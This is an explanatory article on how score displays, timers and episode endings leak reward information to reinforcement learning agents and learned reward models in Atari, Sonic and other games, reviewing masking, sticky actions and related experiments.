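# Score displays, timers and episode endings as leaked reward signals in reinforcement learning

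## How an observation can give away the reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward, a number that the designer attaches to good results. Video games have long been the usual testing ground because a game's score can serve as the reward. But most games also show the score on the screen, often beside a count of lives or a clock, and the program learns from the screen. It can therefore pick up when reward comes, and how much, from a part of the picture that has little to do with playing well. Simulated robots raise a similar problem even without a score display. If every run stops the moment the robot falls over, the stop alone sets falling apart from other events.

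### The basic terms, in one game

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts on an environment. In Seaquest, a game for the Atari 2600 console, the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks, picks up divers and must surface before the oxygen runs out. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented the software most researchers use to run such games. The software outputs frames 160 pixels wide and 210 high, accepts 18 joystick actions, and typically computes the reward at each step as the change in score since the previous frame.

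The state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next. For an Atari game, that is mostly the console's 128 bytes of memory. The agent normally receives an observation instead. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) set the observation format that much later work copied. They turned each frame grey, shrank it, cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacked the last four frames into one input. The stack shows motion that a single frame does not, such as which way a shark is swimming. When the agent acts on every fourth frame, as is common, the stack covers about a quarter of a second of play.

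Mnih and colleagues cropped the frame to a square that roughly covers the playing area. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) points out that such cropping removes the visible score in most games. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, also used stacks of four grey 84 by 84 frames, but theirs still showed the score. The input size alone therefore doesn't tell a reader whether the score was visible.

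A policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. An episode is one run of the game from reset to end. The return is what the agent tries to maximise, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). As a rule of thumb, γ = 1 − 1/T suits an agent expected to last about T steps, so 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps, which is less than seven seconds in Seaquest at fifteen decisions a second. Published scores are not discounted. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) gives the standard measure as the plain sum of rewards over an episode. During training, however, many researchers keep only the sign of each reward,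 as Mnih and colleagues did, so small and large positive rewards both count as 1.

### The value target and the zero at the end

The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect, on average, from state s if it follows its policy. The agent has to estimate it, and the usual method does so one step at a time. Suppose the agent moves from s to s′ and collects reward r. The learning rule then shifts its estimate of V(s) part of the way towards a target:

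y = r + γV(s′)

If r is 1, γ is 0.99 and the current estimate of V(s′) is 10, the target is 10.9. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. Mnih and colleagues estimated a value for each action and used the highest one at s′, but the update has the same structure.

When the game is truly over, the rule changes to y = r, because the value of what follows is zero. "Game over" can be treated as a state that leads only to itself and gives no reward, so its value satisfies V = 0 + γV, and for any γ below 1 the only solution is zero. A neural network outputs some number for any picture, including the last one before a reset. If the rule used that number instead of zero, and it happened to be 10, losing the final submarine would look about as good as having ten more points to come.

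The learning program needs a signal that the episode has ended, and that signal affects what it learns. In a game whose rewards are all positive, writing a zero into the target when the episode ends makes ending the worst possible outcome, even though the designer may have meant the zero only as bookkeeping.

A learner should not treat the remaining value as zero after every episode ending. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes the successor to the widely used OpenAI Gym library, separates termination, an end that follows from the state reached, from truncation, a cut made because time ran out although the task could have continued. The remaining value is zero after a termination, but after a truncation the learner should go on using its estimate of V(s′). The paper's example is a race over a set number of laps. If the finish is a termination, a car can cross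 the line at a speed that would put it into the wall a second later, because the episode ends before the crash. If the finish is only a truncation, the agent has reason to drive as though the race continued, so it will drive a little more slowly and much more safely.

### The Markov property and state aliasing

The target works only if s′ contains everything relevant to the future. The name for this condition is the Markov property, and Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, write it as follows:

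P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …, s₀, a₀)

Once the present state and action are known, the past adds nothing to the forecast. An emulator's state meets this condition, but what the agent receives often does not. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015) observes that a single screen is not enough in most Atari games. Because the games are deterministic, the entire history of play would determine the next screen, but agents usually act on only the last few screens. Stacking these frames provides recent information, such as the direction a shark is moving, but cannot recover anything that happened a minute ago.

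When an observation leaves out part of the state, two states with different futures can look the same, which is called state aliasing. Murphy gives the example of a robot whose camera shows a door, but many places in the building have a similar door, and each place calls for a different action. Suppose an image comes from a state with value v₁ in a fraction p of cases and from a state with value v₂ in the rest. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict p·v₁ + (1 − p)·v₂ for that image, which may be wrong for both states.

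### What counts as a reward leak

A reward leak is a part of the observation, or of the way episodes begin and end, that reveals the reward or its timing without requiring an understanding of the task. The score display is the clearest example. The reward is the change in score, and a stack of four frames shows the score at several successive moments, so an agent can compute the reward for a recent step by subtraction. Reducing rewards to their sign makes this even easier. In Seaquest, where scoring only adds points, the reward is then 1 if the digits changed and 0 otherwise, so an agent can determine it without recognizing a shark.

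An observation can leak the amount of reward. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) deliberately put the reward on the screen. Their robot plays Atari games with a real joystick and a camera, and it has to receive the reward through the camera too. A tag beside the game shows whether the current reward is 0, 1 or −1, and a second tag changes with every non-zero reward, so that two in quick succession are not mistaken for one. Separate software decodes the tags and crops the camera picture to the game screen. The cropping removes the tags, but it does not remove a score that the game draws inside its own frame.

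An observation can also leak progress or time. If a level always unfolds in the same way, a clock is a good guide to how far the player has come and which button to press next, even though it contains no reward. A score that only rises can serve the same purpose. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) note in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary observations, such as the distance a robot has covered, also correlate with elapsed time. Removing the clock or score digits may therefore not remove the information about time.

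The ending of an episode can also leak the reward, even when nothing visible gives it away, because the signal that a life is gone or the game is over is part of the episode's structure. Many researchers use life-loss termination, in which the learner treats each lost life as the end of an episode even though the game goes on. This inserts the zero described in the previous section at every death. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that endings which depend on the agent's behaviour "encode information about the task even when the reward function is not observable".

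Some parts of the heads-up display (HUD), the score, lives, timer and gauges that a game draws over the scene, are legitimate observations. In Seaquest, an oxygen bar at the bottom of the screen refills when the submarine surfaces. Without it, the agent would have to guess when to go up. The bar shows part of the game's state that the player has to act on, unlike a running total of how well the player has done so far.

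### Two kinds of harm

Whether a leak matters depends on what the learner already has. Most Atari agents receive the reward through a separate channel at every step, so the score display gives them no new information about it. It would be odd to call reading the display cheating, since human players can read it too. But the policy may come to rely on it as a shortcut that fails when the surroundings change. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) found in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* that agents did better on new levels of Sonic the Hedgehog if the scoreboard had been covered during training.

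More recent work suggests that agents take shortcuts in many games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) describe an example from Pong. The opponent's paddle follows the ball by a fixed rule, so trained agents use the height of that paddle to work out where the ball is, and they play worse once the paddle stops moving. The researchers also altered 17 Atari games, mostly in ways that make them no harder, for example by stopping the cars in a game about crossing a road. When a game has become no harder, a drop in performance suggests that the agent had learned the wrong thing. Every type of agent they tested performed worse overall, while people, in a companion study with 128 participants, coped far better. The changes affected colours, objects and opponents but not score displays, so this is evidence that agents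 readily take shortcuts, but not that they use score displays as one.

A visible score can also undermine the experiment itself. Some experiments withhold the reward from the learner to test whether it can infer the goal from human judgements. A common set-up trains a reward model, a network that predicts reward from observations, and then trains the policy on its predictions. If the score is on the screen, the reward model can learn to read it, and a good result then shows very little about learning from people. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* therefore covered the score with black in all seven of its Atari games and withheld the life-loss and episode-end signals. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used the same setting, in which the agent receives no game reward. Michaud and colleagues later showed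 that the concern was justified when they found a Seaquest reward model that attended mainly to the score display.

The first kind of shortcut eventually shows up as a bad score somewhere, but a spoiled experiment can look like a success indefinitely. The spoiled experiment therefore seems the more serious problem for research on learning human goals.

### When the agent needs the clock

The opposite fault is to hide something that affects the return. Bellemare and colleagues ended any episode that reached 18,000 frames, or five minutes of play. Some cap was necessary, because in Tennis an agent could otherwise prolong a game forever by never serving. But the surrounding software imposes the cap, and nothing on the screen shows how much time is left. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, where a good agent never dies, *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019)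 reports scores about six times as high with a 30-minute cap as with a five-minute cap.

This is state aliasing, where different states look the same to the learner. In a game that gives a reward of 1 at every step, with γ = 0.99, the value of any state is 100 with no time limit, about 87 with 200 steps left, and 9.6 with 10 steps left, but all three situations can produce the same picture. If the learner treats the time limit as a termination, its target for that picture is sometimes r and sometimes r + γV(s′), and it learns an average. Pardo and colleagues built a small grid world in which this confusion led the agent towards goals it had no time to reach.

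Cutting Atari episodes off at five minutes probably does only modest harm. Five minutes is about 4,500 decisions, and if a learner looks about 100 steps ahead, the cutoff affects only about the last 2 per cent of them. The harm is much greater when episodes are short or the discount factor is close to 1.

The remedy depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. Pardo and colleagues argue that if the agent must do as well as it can in a fixed period, the observation should include the time remaining, because the Markov property fails without it. If the limit exists only to make training convenient, the cutoff is a truncation, so the learner should bootstrap through it and the agent does not need a clock. The same on-screen timer can therefore be a leak in one task and necessary in another, depending on whether the time left changes what the agent can still earn in the task it is meant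 to learn. Even a necessary timer carries some risk, because when the start is always the same and nothing is random, an optimal policy can rely on the time alone and ignore the rest of the observation, as Pardo and colleagues point out.

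## Score displays read by learned reward models

When the score is visible, the four stacked frames that a reward model receives already contain what it has to predict. The network doesn't have to read the score, which would be difficult because a digit is only a few pixels wide in frames this small.

### Detecting a point without reading a digit

Suppose a torpedo in Seaquest hits a shark and the score goes from 120 to 140. With the reward reduced to its sign, the stack goes through these stages:

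| Step | Score in the four frames, oldest first | Do the two newest frames differ? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the hit | 120, 120, 120, 120 | No | 0 |
| The hit | 120, 120, 120, 140 | Yes | 1 |
| One step later | 120, 120, 140, 140 | No | 0 |
| Two steps later | 120, 140, 140, 140 | No | 0 |

The reward is 1 exactly when the score box in the newest frame differs from the score box in the frame before it. A convolutional network, the standard type for images, can begin this comparison in its first layer. That layer applies filters, small sets of weights that slide across the picture, and each filter has separate weights for each of the four frames. A filter with weight +1 on the newest frame, −1 on the frame before it and 0 on the two older ones subtracts the previous frame from the newest. In the score box, the 1 and the final 0 cancel out, but the middle digit leaves nonzero values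 at the pixels that belong to only the 2 or only the 4.

Sharks and torpedoes move, so the subtraction leaves traces all over the screen. But the score box stays in one place, so later layers can give weight to that area and ignore the rest. The network outputs 1 if the difference there is large enough. The same weights work for 140 to 160 and for 990 to 1,010 without identifying the digits, because adding points always changes at least one of them. This would not be enough only if the model had to predict the number of points, because it would then have to tell a gain of 20 from a gain of 50.

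Predicting the same reward from the scene is much harder, because the network has to find a torpedo and a shark anywhere in the water, moving in either direction, and tell a hit from a near miss. Both rules fit the training data, but the one based on the score box is far simpler, so the network may well learn it first.

### Seaquest and Breakout

Michaud and colleagues looked for such rules inside trained reward models. They recorded an expert policy's games along with the true rewards, then trained a network by regression to predict the reward at each step. This is easier than learning from people, whose judgements are noisy and often biased, and it means that bad labels can't explain any wrong rule the reward model learns.

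The researchers made occlusion maps to find out which parts of the picture affected the predicted reward. The method blurs one small region of the observation with a Gaussian filter, runs the network again and records how much the predicted reward changes. Repeating this across the whole picture gives a heat map. Blurring the score box smears the digits, so it should change the output of a network that compares them but not the output of one that tracks the sharks.

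In Seaquest, the score display was the region that mattered most consistently. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, it was the ball. Breakout also displays a score, and Michaud and colleagues traced the difference to timing. Seaquest updates its display on the same step as the reward, but Breakout updates it one step later. When a Breakout reward is due, the display still shows the old score, and by the time it changes, the correct prediction is usually 0 again. The display is therefore little help to a network that has to predict the reward at each step. The ball is more useful because no reward can come while it is far from the bricks, and one is likely when it is close to them and moving towards them.

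The researchers then ran the same models, which had been trained with the score visible, on screens with the score removed. The Breakout model still output 0 and 1 at the right moments, but the Seaquest model's predictions became much noisier. This agrees with the heat maps, so it seems safe to say that the Seaquest model depended on the display. However, the test covers only two Atari games, and only one showed the leak.

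### Returns with and without the display

A reward model's practical value depends on the policy it produces. Michaud and colleagues trained policies for 10 million steps with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Some policies learned from the true reward and others from the reward models trained with the score visible. The table gives the true return of each policy.

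| Game and display | Policy trained on true reward | Policy trained on learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

These returns must be in game points, because Breakout has 216 bricks in all and a reward of 1 per brick could not add up to 360.

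In the last row, a policy trained on the Seaquest model's noisy output still reached 540, about three-quarters of the figure with the display, even though the model had lost its main source of information. Noise alone does limited harm in reinforcement learning because training averages over millions of steps. Suppose the model outputs the true reward plus an error whose average is b in every situation. In a task that never ends, this raises the expected return of every policy by b/(1 − γ), which is 100b for γ = 0.99, so the best policy stays the same. Only errors that favour some behaviour over others mislead a policy.

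Michaud and colleagues had seen something similar in a small grid world, where the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block. Their reward model had learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 if none was. This matches the true reward when there is only one goal block, because the agent covers it on arrival. When there was a second goal block, the output on reaching a goal fell to about 0. But the output was slightly negative everywhere else, so reaching a goal still gave the highest reward, and policies trained on this reward did almost exactly as well as policies trained on the true one.

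An agent can also reach 540 points in Seaquest without a good reward model. The agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained from preferences, with the score hidden, never learned to surface for air, but those trained without demonstrations still scored about 800 to 1,000. A policy can apparently collect several hundred points by shooting whatever comes near.

The column for the true reward is harder to explain. Policies trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, by 28% in Breakout and 47% in Seaquest, even though their training used no learned reward model. The score may help a policy in some other way, for instance by showing how far the game has progressed. The drops may also be due to chance. Michaud and colleagues do not discuss them.

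Chance could plausibly explain the gap between 360 and 259, because the table has one figure per cell and the paper gives neither the number of training runs nor any measure of spread. Runs of the same algorithm can end with very different scores. Ibarz and colleagues ran each of their main experiments three times and found Breakout especially noisy, since the score depends greatly on whether the agent happens to discover that it can tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball around behind it.

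Even at face value, the table does not show that reading the display made the Seaquest reward model fragile. If it had, removing the score should have hurt the policy trained on that model more than the policy trained on the true reward, but the return fell by 24% for the first and 47% for the second. In Breakout, the return on the learned reward fell by 37% even though the model's predictions had not changed, so either luck or the policy's own use of the display must explain that fall. The table also lacks the most useful comparison, a reward model trained from the start with the score hidden. I would rely mainly on the heat maps and the removal test, and very little on the returns.

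### Why a late display does not protect preference learning

It would be natural to conclude that Breakout is safe. That may be true of regression on single steps, but preference learning works differently. What follows is a deduction, which Michaud and colleagues did not test. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* and in the work of Ibarz and colleagues, a judge compares two clips of Atari play, each 25 steps long. Training then adjusts the predicted rewards r̂ so that the preferred clip gets the higher total:

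P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σr̂₁) / (exp(Σr̂₁) + exp(Σr̂₂))

Here Σr̂₁ and Σr̂₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip. The formula uses only these totals, so the result is the same whichever step of a clip the model assigns a reward to.

Now take a model that outputs 1 whenever the digits change, in a game whose display is one step late. Its output at step t is the true reward of the step before, rₜ₋₁, and its total over a clip is

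Σr̂ₜ = Σrₜ + r₀ − r₂₅

The total is wrong only at the edges of the clip, because it includes any reward from the step just before the clip and misses any reward on the last step. If each step independently has a 5% chance of earning points, the two edge rewards differ in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 10%, of clips, and the total is off by a single reward in those clips.

The same model does poorly at regression on single steps. Its mean squared error is 0.095, twice the 0.0475 of a model that ignores the screen and always outputs 0.05. Regression therefore discourages the network from using a late display, whereas with clip comparisons a late display is almost as useful as an immediate one. Training a policy on the late reward would also make little difference, since a one-step delay reduces a reward's value by 1% at γ = 0.99. If this is right, a preference experiment should hide the score as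 carefully in Breakout as in Seaquest.

How well the display predicts the labels also depends on who judges. In most of their experiments, Ibarz and colleagues used a synthetic judge, a program that prefers the clip with the higher true reward. A reward model that tracked the score could match that judge almost perfectly. Human judges followed the score less closely. In Pong and Breakout they put hitting the ball ahead of scoring points, and in Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which the game's score ignores. A model that relied only on the score would predict these labels less accurately, so the leak is probably worst with synthetic judges.

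### Masks in preference learning

Researchers were hiding the score years before Michaud and colleagues measured the leak. In 2017, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* blacked out the score area because the display could make the reward trivial to infer. It also covered the count of enemy ships in Beam Rider and the speedometer in Enduro, a racing game. Ibarz and colleagues describe Enduro as awarding points continuously at a rate proportional to the car's speed, which would make the speedometer nearly a display of the current reward. The 2017 paper lists no mask for the lives counter, although it withheld the separate life-loss signal. Ibarz and colleagues also blacked out the score to prevent the model from inferring the reward from it, and they mention no other mask.

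In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) present T-REX, a method that takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best and trains a reward model to give the better ones higher total reward. They masked the score and the number of lives in every game, both when training the reward model and when using it. They worried that the network would look only at the score and learn to recognise, say, how many digits it had.

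The way T-REX makes its comparisons could let its reward model rely on the score display. In most games, it compares snippets of 50 to 100 observations, and the snippet from the better demonstration never starts earlier than the other one. Where the score can only rise, the better snippet will usually show the larger number. The model would not need to compare frames, because a four-digit score lights up more pixels than a three-digit one, and that difference alone would often be enough to order the snippets correctly. A delay in the display would not prevent this.

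Brown and colleagues also masked several gauges in particular games:

- in Beam Rider, the sector number and the enemy ships left
- in Enduro, the bottom half of the dashboard, which shows the car's position in the race
- in Seaquest, the divers collected and the oxygen gauge
- in Hero, the power level and the inventory

Some of this, such as the oxygen gauge, is information a good reward model could use, so a wider mask removes more leaked reward signals but also hides more information about the task.

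The mask left Enduro's odometer visible. An odometer counts distance covered, so it rises with progress much as a score does. Brown and colleagues made heat maps of their trained reward models by covering one 3-by-3 patch at a time. The Seaquest model responded mainly to the submarine and nearby enemies, and the Breakout model mainly to the remaining bricks, with some response to the ball and paddle, as one would hope. The Enduro model, however, also responded to the odometer. Heat maps show what changes a model's output, not what a policy will learn from it. The Enduro policy scored 587, against 84 for the best demonstration, and the paper does not test how much the odometer contributed.

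T-REX did better than its best demonstration in seven of eight games, counting the best of three runs in each. A reward model can therefore be useful without the score in its input, although the Enduro result is somewhat suspect.

Masks can also cause problems if they aren't the same in all the data, because the agent observes the mask too. Ibarz and colleagues trained their agents partly on human demonstrations, and had to black out the score in both the demonstrations and the agents' own frames. At one point the two masks were slightly misaligned, and the agents' scores dropped to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations. Adding noise and regularization to make the agents less sensitive to the mismatch only hurt their performance.

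### Vision-language models that judge game video

Many recent reward models for games are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. They can often read words and numbers on a screen without any training on the game, so they don't have to discover the score box first. Some systems use on-screen information deliberately, as Javed and colleagues do with their reward tags. Schmid and Frosio (2026), in *VLMs for Videogame Data Annotation*, describe another such system, Motif, in which a language model judges the on-screen text and its judgements become an extra reward.

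Schmid and Frosio themselves ask about events. They show a model five frames of a racing game, taken a twentieth of a second apart, and ask whether the car is in the middle of the road, moving forward or hitting the barrier. The model's answer, a number from 0 to 100, is the reward. In one example, from the demolition-derby game Wreckfest, the car is scraping along the barrier and the words "CRITICAL DAMAGE" are on the screen in every frame. Asked whether the car hits the barrier, Nemotron2-12B answers yes and cites the warning as evidence. The answer is correct, but the same reasoning would give a yes for any damaged car anywhere on the track. Qwen-3.5 attributes the warning to earlier damage because it is already there in the first frame, but misses the contact. The warning is like a score of 140 in all four frames of a stack, which shows that points were scored at some time but not that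 any were scored just now.

It is unclear how many errors come from on-screen text. The barrier question was difficult in any case. On Trackmania, a racing game with simpler graphics, ChatGPT-5.4 scored 70 out of 100 on F1, which balances false alarms against missed events, while Qwen-3.5 scored 39 and Nemotron2-12B scored 21.

In a companion paper, *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset*, Schmid and Frosio (2026) trained a driving agent on 25,000 frames of human play that Qwen-3.5 had labelled using the same three questions. None of the questions is about a displayed score, so the reward has to come from the driving. The instructions had a modest effect on the agent. Its car was in the middle of the road 43% of the time when the agent was told to stay there and 37% when it was told to keep away, but the figure for an agent with no instruction was 45%.

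In *Rank-Then-Act*, Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues (2026) hide the score display instead. They train a vision-language model to put shuffled frames from game videos back in order. While an agent plays, the model orders the agent's recent frames, and the reward is the rank correlation between that order and the true one, from −1 to 1. Frames should be easier to order when the agent is making real progress than when its character is wandering back and forth.

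This method would fail if a clock were visible, because the model could sort even shuffled frames by the time shown, and an agent that stood still could earn the full reward. Maksyuta and colleagues cropped their Game Boy videos from 360 rows of pixels to 330, partly to remove cues such as completion time and lives. Their agents then solved one level of the puzzle game Catrap in every run, but completed the opening part of a Kirby game only 7% of the time. The crop may not have removed every such cue, because the training material included 70 YouTube playthroughs with different overlays, and cropping the same strip from each video is unlikely to suit every layout. The paper includes no experiment without the crop, so the crop's effect on the results is unknown.

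Masking each game by hand is impractical for large collections of video. In *GameScrub*, Qazi, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that removes the HUD from game footage without being told where it is. On 100 clips of real play, it removed 90% of the HUD elements that people had verified, compared with 59% for the best earlier tool under the same conditions. The model is intended to produce cleaner video for world models, which are networks that learn to predict how a game's scene will develop. For a reward model, 90% may not be enough, since the remaining 10% could include the score. A general HUD remover would also remove health bars and oxygen gauges that the reward model might need.

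Qazi and colleagues also had to deal with HUD information leaking through the mask. Many video models compress the frames into a coarser code, and each cell of that code mixes information from neighbouring pixels and moments. A mask on the code can therefore leave traces of the HUD in the cells just outside the mask. The pipeline that prepares their training data had a removal score of 85.7 when it filled in the HUD area before compression, and 59.2 without that step. The black rectangles of 2017 avoid the problem because they cover the pixels before any network processes them.

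## Scores and timers used by policies as markers of progress

The policies that Michaud and colleagues trained on the true reward did worse without the score display, even though they didn't need it to infer the reward. If that wasn't chance, they may have used the score as a marker of progress. This can help a policy estimate how much reward is still to come. In a game that always unfolds the same way, it can also help the policy pick the next move.

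### Progress and the value estimate

Many game-playing agents use one neural network with two outputs, the policy and an estimate of the value V(s). Estimating the value requires information about how much of the game is left, even when the right action doesn't depend on it. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two levels of Ninja, a game in which the player earns 10 for reaching a goal that always lies to the right. The opening scenes differ only in colours and background patterns, and the player should move right in both. But a trained agent takes 24 steps to finish the first level and 50 to finish the second. With γ = 0.99, the opening scene therefore has a value of 7.9 in the first level and 6.1 in the second. The network can predict both values only if it distinguishes the levels, for instance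 by the colour of the background. Since the policy uses the same internal features, its actions may come to depend on the background too.

A score display can give the value output useful information. Breakout has 216 bricks, in two identical walls that appear one after the other. Clearing the first wall makes a full wall of new points available, but there is nothing more to win after the second. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) quotes a 2016 remark by Zahavy and colleagues, who noted that only the score distinguishes the second wall from the first. They suspected that an agent overfitted to the score pixels would have trouble with the second wall, and suggested training an agent without those pixels.

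Raileanu and Fergus tried to keep information about progress through an episode out of the policy. They used a separate network to estimate value and trained the policy network to predict the advantage instead. The advantage is how much better an action is than what the policy would usually do, and it depends less than value on how many steps remain. They also trained another network to tell from the policy's internal features which of two observations came first in an episode, and trained the features so that it couldn't. If a score only rises, its digits show which of two frames came first, so this training should in principle remove the digits from the policy's features. The method gave the best results of its time on new levels of Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels.

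### Replaying a memorised game

The original Atari console had no source of randomness, and the Arcade Learning Environment inherited this. A given game always starts in the same state, and the same button presses lead to the same result. An agent can therefore earn a high score by repeating a fixed list of actions while ignoring the screen.

A policy network that receives four frames has no step counter, so to follow a fixed list of actions it needs something in the picture that shows its place in the list. A score or a clock can do this. Suppose a maze has three junctions that look alike, the best route is right, up, right, and the player earns 10 points between one junction and the next. The policy "at 0 go right, at 10 go up, at 20 go right" then plays perfectly. It can ignore the enemies because they too are in the same places every time.

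*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) used a program called the Brute to measure how well memorising can score. The Brute keeps a tree of the action sequences it has tried and the rewards they earned, follows the best sequence so far, and occasionally tries a random action to look for a better one. In a deterministic game, one attempt at each action is enough to know its result. In an earlier comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

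The same paper proposed sticky actions as a remedy. At every frame, the software ignores the agent's new action with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous one. The delay is usually short. If the agent chooses an action every four frames, the chance that the old action lasts all four is 0.25⁴, or 0.4%. But a memorised list works only if every change of action happens on time, and the chance of 20 consecutive changes doing so is 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. The table compares the Brute with DQN (deep Q-network), the method developed from the work of Mnih and colleagues. Each score is the average of the last 100 episodes in 50 million frames of training.

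| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost between 62% and 96% of its score in the four games where it had a substantial score to lose. DQN lost 11% in Asterix and changed by 3% or less elsewhere, so it can play well without determinism. The table does not show that DQN avoids memorising when the game is deterministic, because the researchers trained fresh agents under each rule. An agent might memorise in the deterministic game, learn a sounder strategy in the random one, and score about the same in both.

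Other ways of adding randomness are weaker. Some researchers make the agent do nothing for a random number of steps at the beginning, or start it from a random point in a human's game. After that the game is as deterministic as before, and methods like the Brute still do well.

Sticky actions defeat an agent that plays a list of actions by counting steps, but they should do less against one that uses the score to keep its place in the list. In the maze, a late turn delays the player by a few frames, so an agent counting steps would soon be turning in the wrong places. The score changes only when the player has covered the next stretch, so an agent that reads it finds its place again. A clock does not help in the same way, because it runs whether or not the player has moved. This is an inference from how sticky actions work, and none of the experiments below tests it directly. Enemies also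 complicate it, because after a delay they may no longer be in the positions that the list depends on.

Sticky actions do not remove other kinds of shortcuts. Blüml and colleagues tested agents on altered Atari games. The agents had trained for 200 million frames with the usual 0.25 chance of repeating the previous action, and they still did worse when the games became easier. In Space Invaders, one alteration moved the player's shields by only one to three pixels.

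### Sonic with and without the scoreboard

The clearest evidence that a display can mark progress comes from Sonic the Hedgehog, in which the player runs and jumps through a level from left to right. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark of 58 levels from three Sonic games, with 47 for training and 11 for testing. The reward is proportional to the distance covered to the right and totals 9,000 for completing any level, regardless of length, with a bonus of up to 1,000 for speed.

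Song and colleagues trained policies on the 47 levels until they reached a reward of about 5,000, which corresponds to a little more than half of an average level. They then made saliency maps, which are heat maps like those Michaud and colleagues made of their reward models. The maps highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the top left corner, as well as clouds and background textures, which slide backwards as the character runs forwards. The points and the time aren't directly connected to the reward, which is distance, but both grow as the character advances, so the policy can still use them to estimate roughly where it is.

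In a follow-up experiment, Song and colleagues trained a policy that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached 5,000 in training. In another, they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training and tested the policies on the 11 new levels. They used both NatureCNN (the small convolutional network of the early DQN agents) and the deeper IMPALA network.

| Network | Test reward, scoreboard visible | Test reward, scoreboard covered | Gain |
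|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 1,052 | 1,141 | 8% |
| IMPALA | 1,130 | 1,250 | 11% |

The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the gains are about two and three standard deviations. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs. With three runs per setting, the standard error of each difference would be about 33, and neither gain would look like chance. The agreement between the two networks also makes the gains more convincing.

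The scoreboard explains only a small part of the overfitting, though. NatureCNN fell from about 5,000 on the training levels to 1,052 on the new ones, a gap of nearly 4,000. Covering the scoreboard closed 89 of that gap, or about 2%, and about 3% for IMPALA. The policies evidently had many other ways to memorise the training levels, and the saliency on clouds and textures suggests that these were among them.

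The scoreboard-only result is remarkable but hard to interpret. If every level starts at zero points and zero seconds, the policy cannot tell at first which of the 47 levels it is in. It has to open all of them with the same moves, and can treat them differently only once the points and ring counts diverge. It may get a long way by running right and jumping often. The game also draws its digits directly over the scenery, so a rectangle cut out around the scoreboard might include some background. Training an agent on a completely black screen would show how much of the 5,000 requires no information from the screen.

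Blind play works to some extent in Sonic. Nichol and colleagues tested JERK (Just Enough Retained Knowledge), an algorithm that doesn't use the screen. It tries simple movements, records the average reward of each sequence, and replays the best sequences more and more often. With a million steps of practice on each test level, JERK averaged 1,904, while PPO, which does use the screen, averaged 1,489 when trained from scratch on the same levels. Both scored far below people, who averaged 7,438.

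This is a little surprising because the benchmark requires random delays to discourage scripted play. The delays are milder than the Atari version. Each action lasts four frames and, with probability 0.25, starts one frame late, which is the longest delay possible. Song and colleagues attribute the link between the timer and progress to determinism. Even if they kept the random delays, delays of a sixtieth of a second each would leave the timer a fairly good guide to the character's position.

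### Features that hold in every level and features that don't

Song and colleagues built a simple model of what went wrong in Sonic. Let s be the state of the game and θ the level. The agent's observation is

o = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

where f produces features that mean the same thing in every level, such as the character, the monsters and the items, g produces features whose relation to the state changes from level to level, and h combines the two into one picture. The game itself is identical in every level of the model, and only the observation differs. If a policy does worse on a new level, the fault must therefore lie in how it reads the picture. In real Sonic levels the layout changes too.

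The timer fits this model somewhat indirectly. Its digits look the same in every level, but the place the character has reached when they appear varies, so 0:20 goes with a pit in one level and a spring in another.

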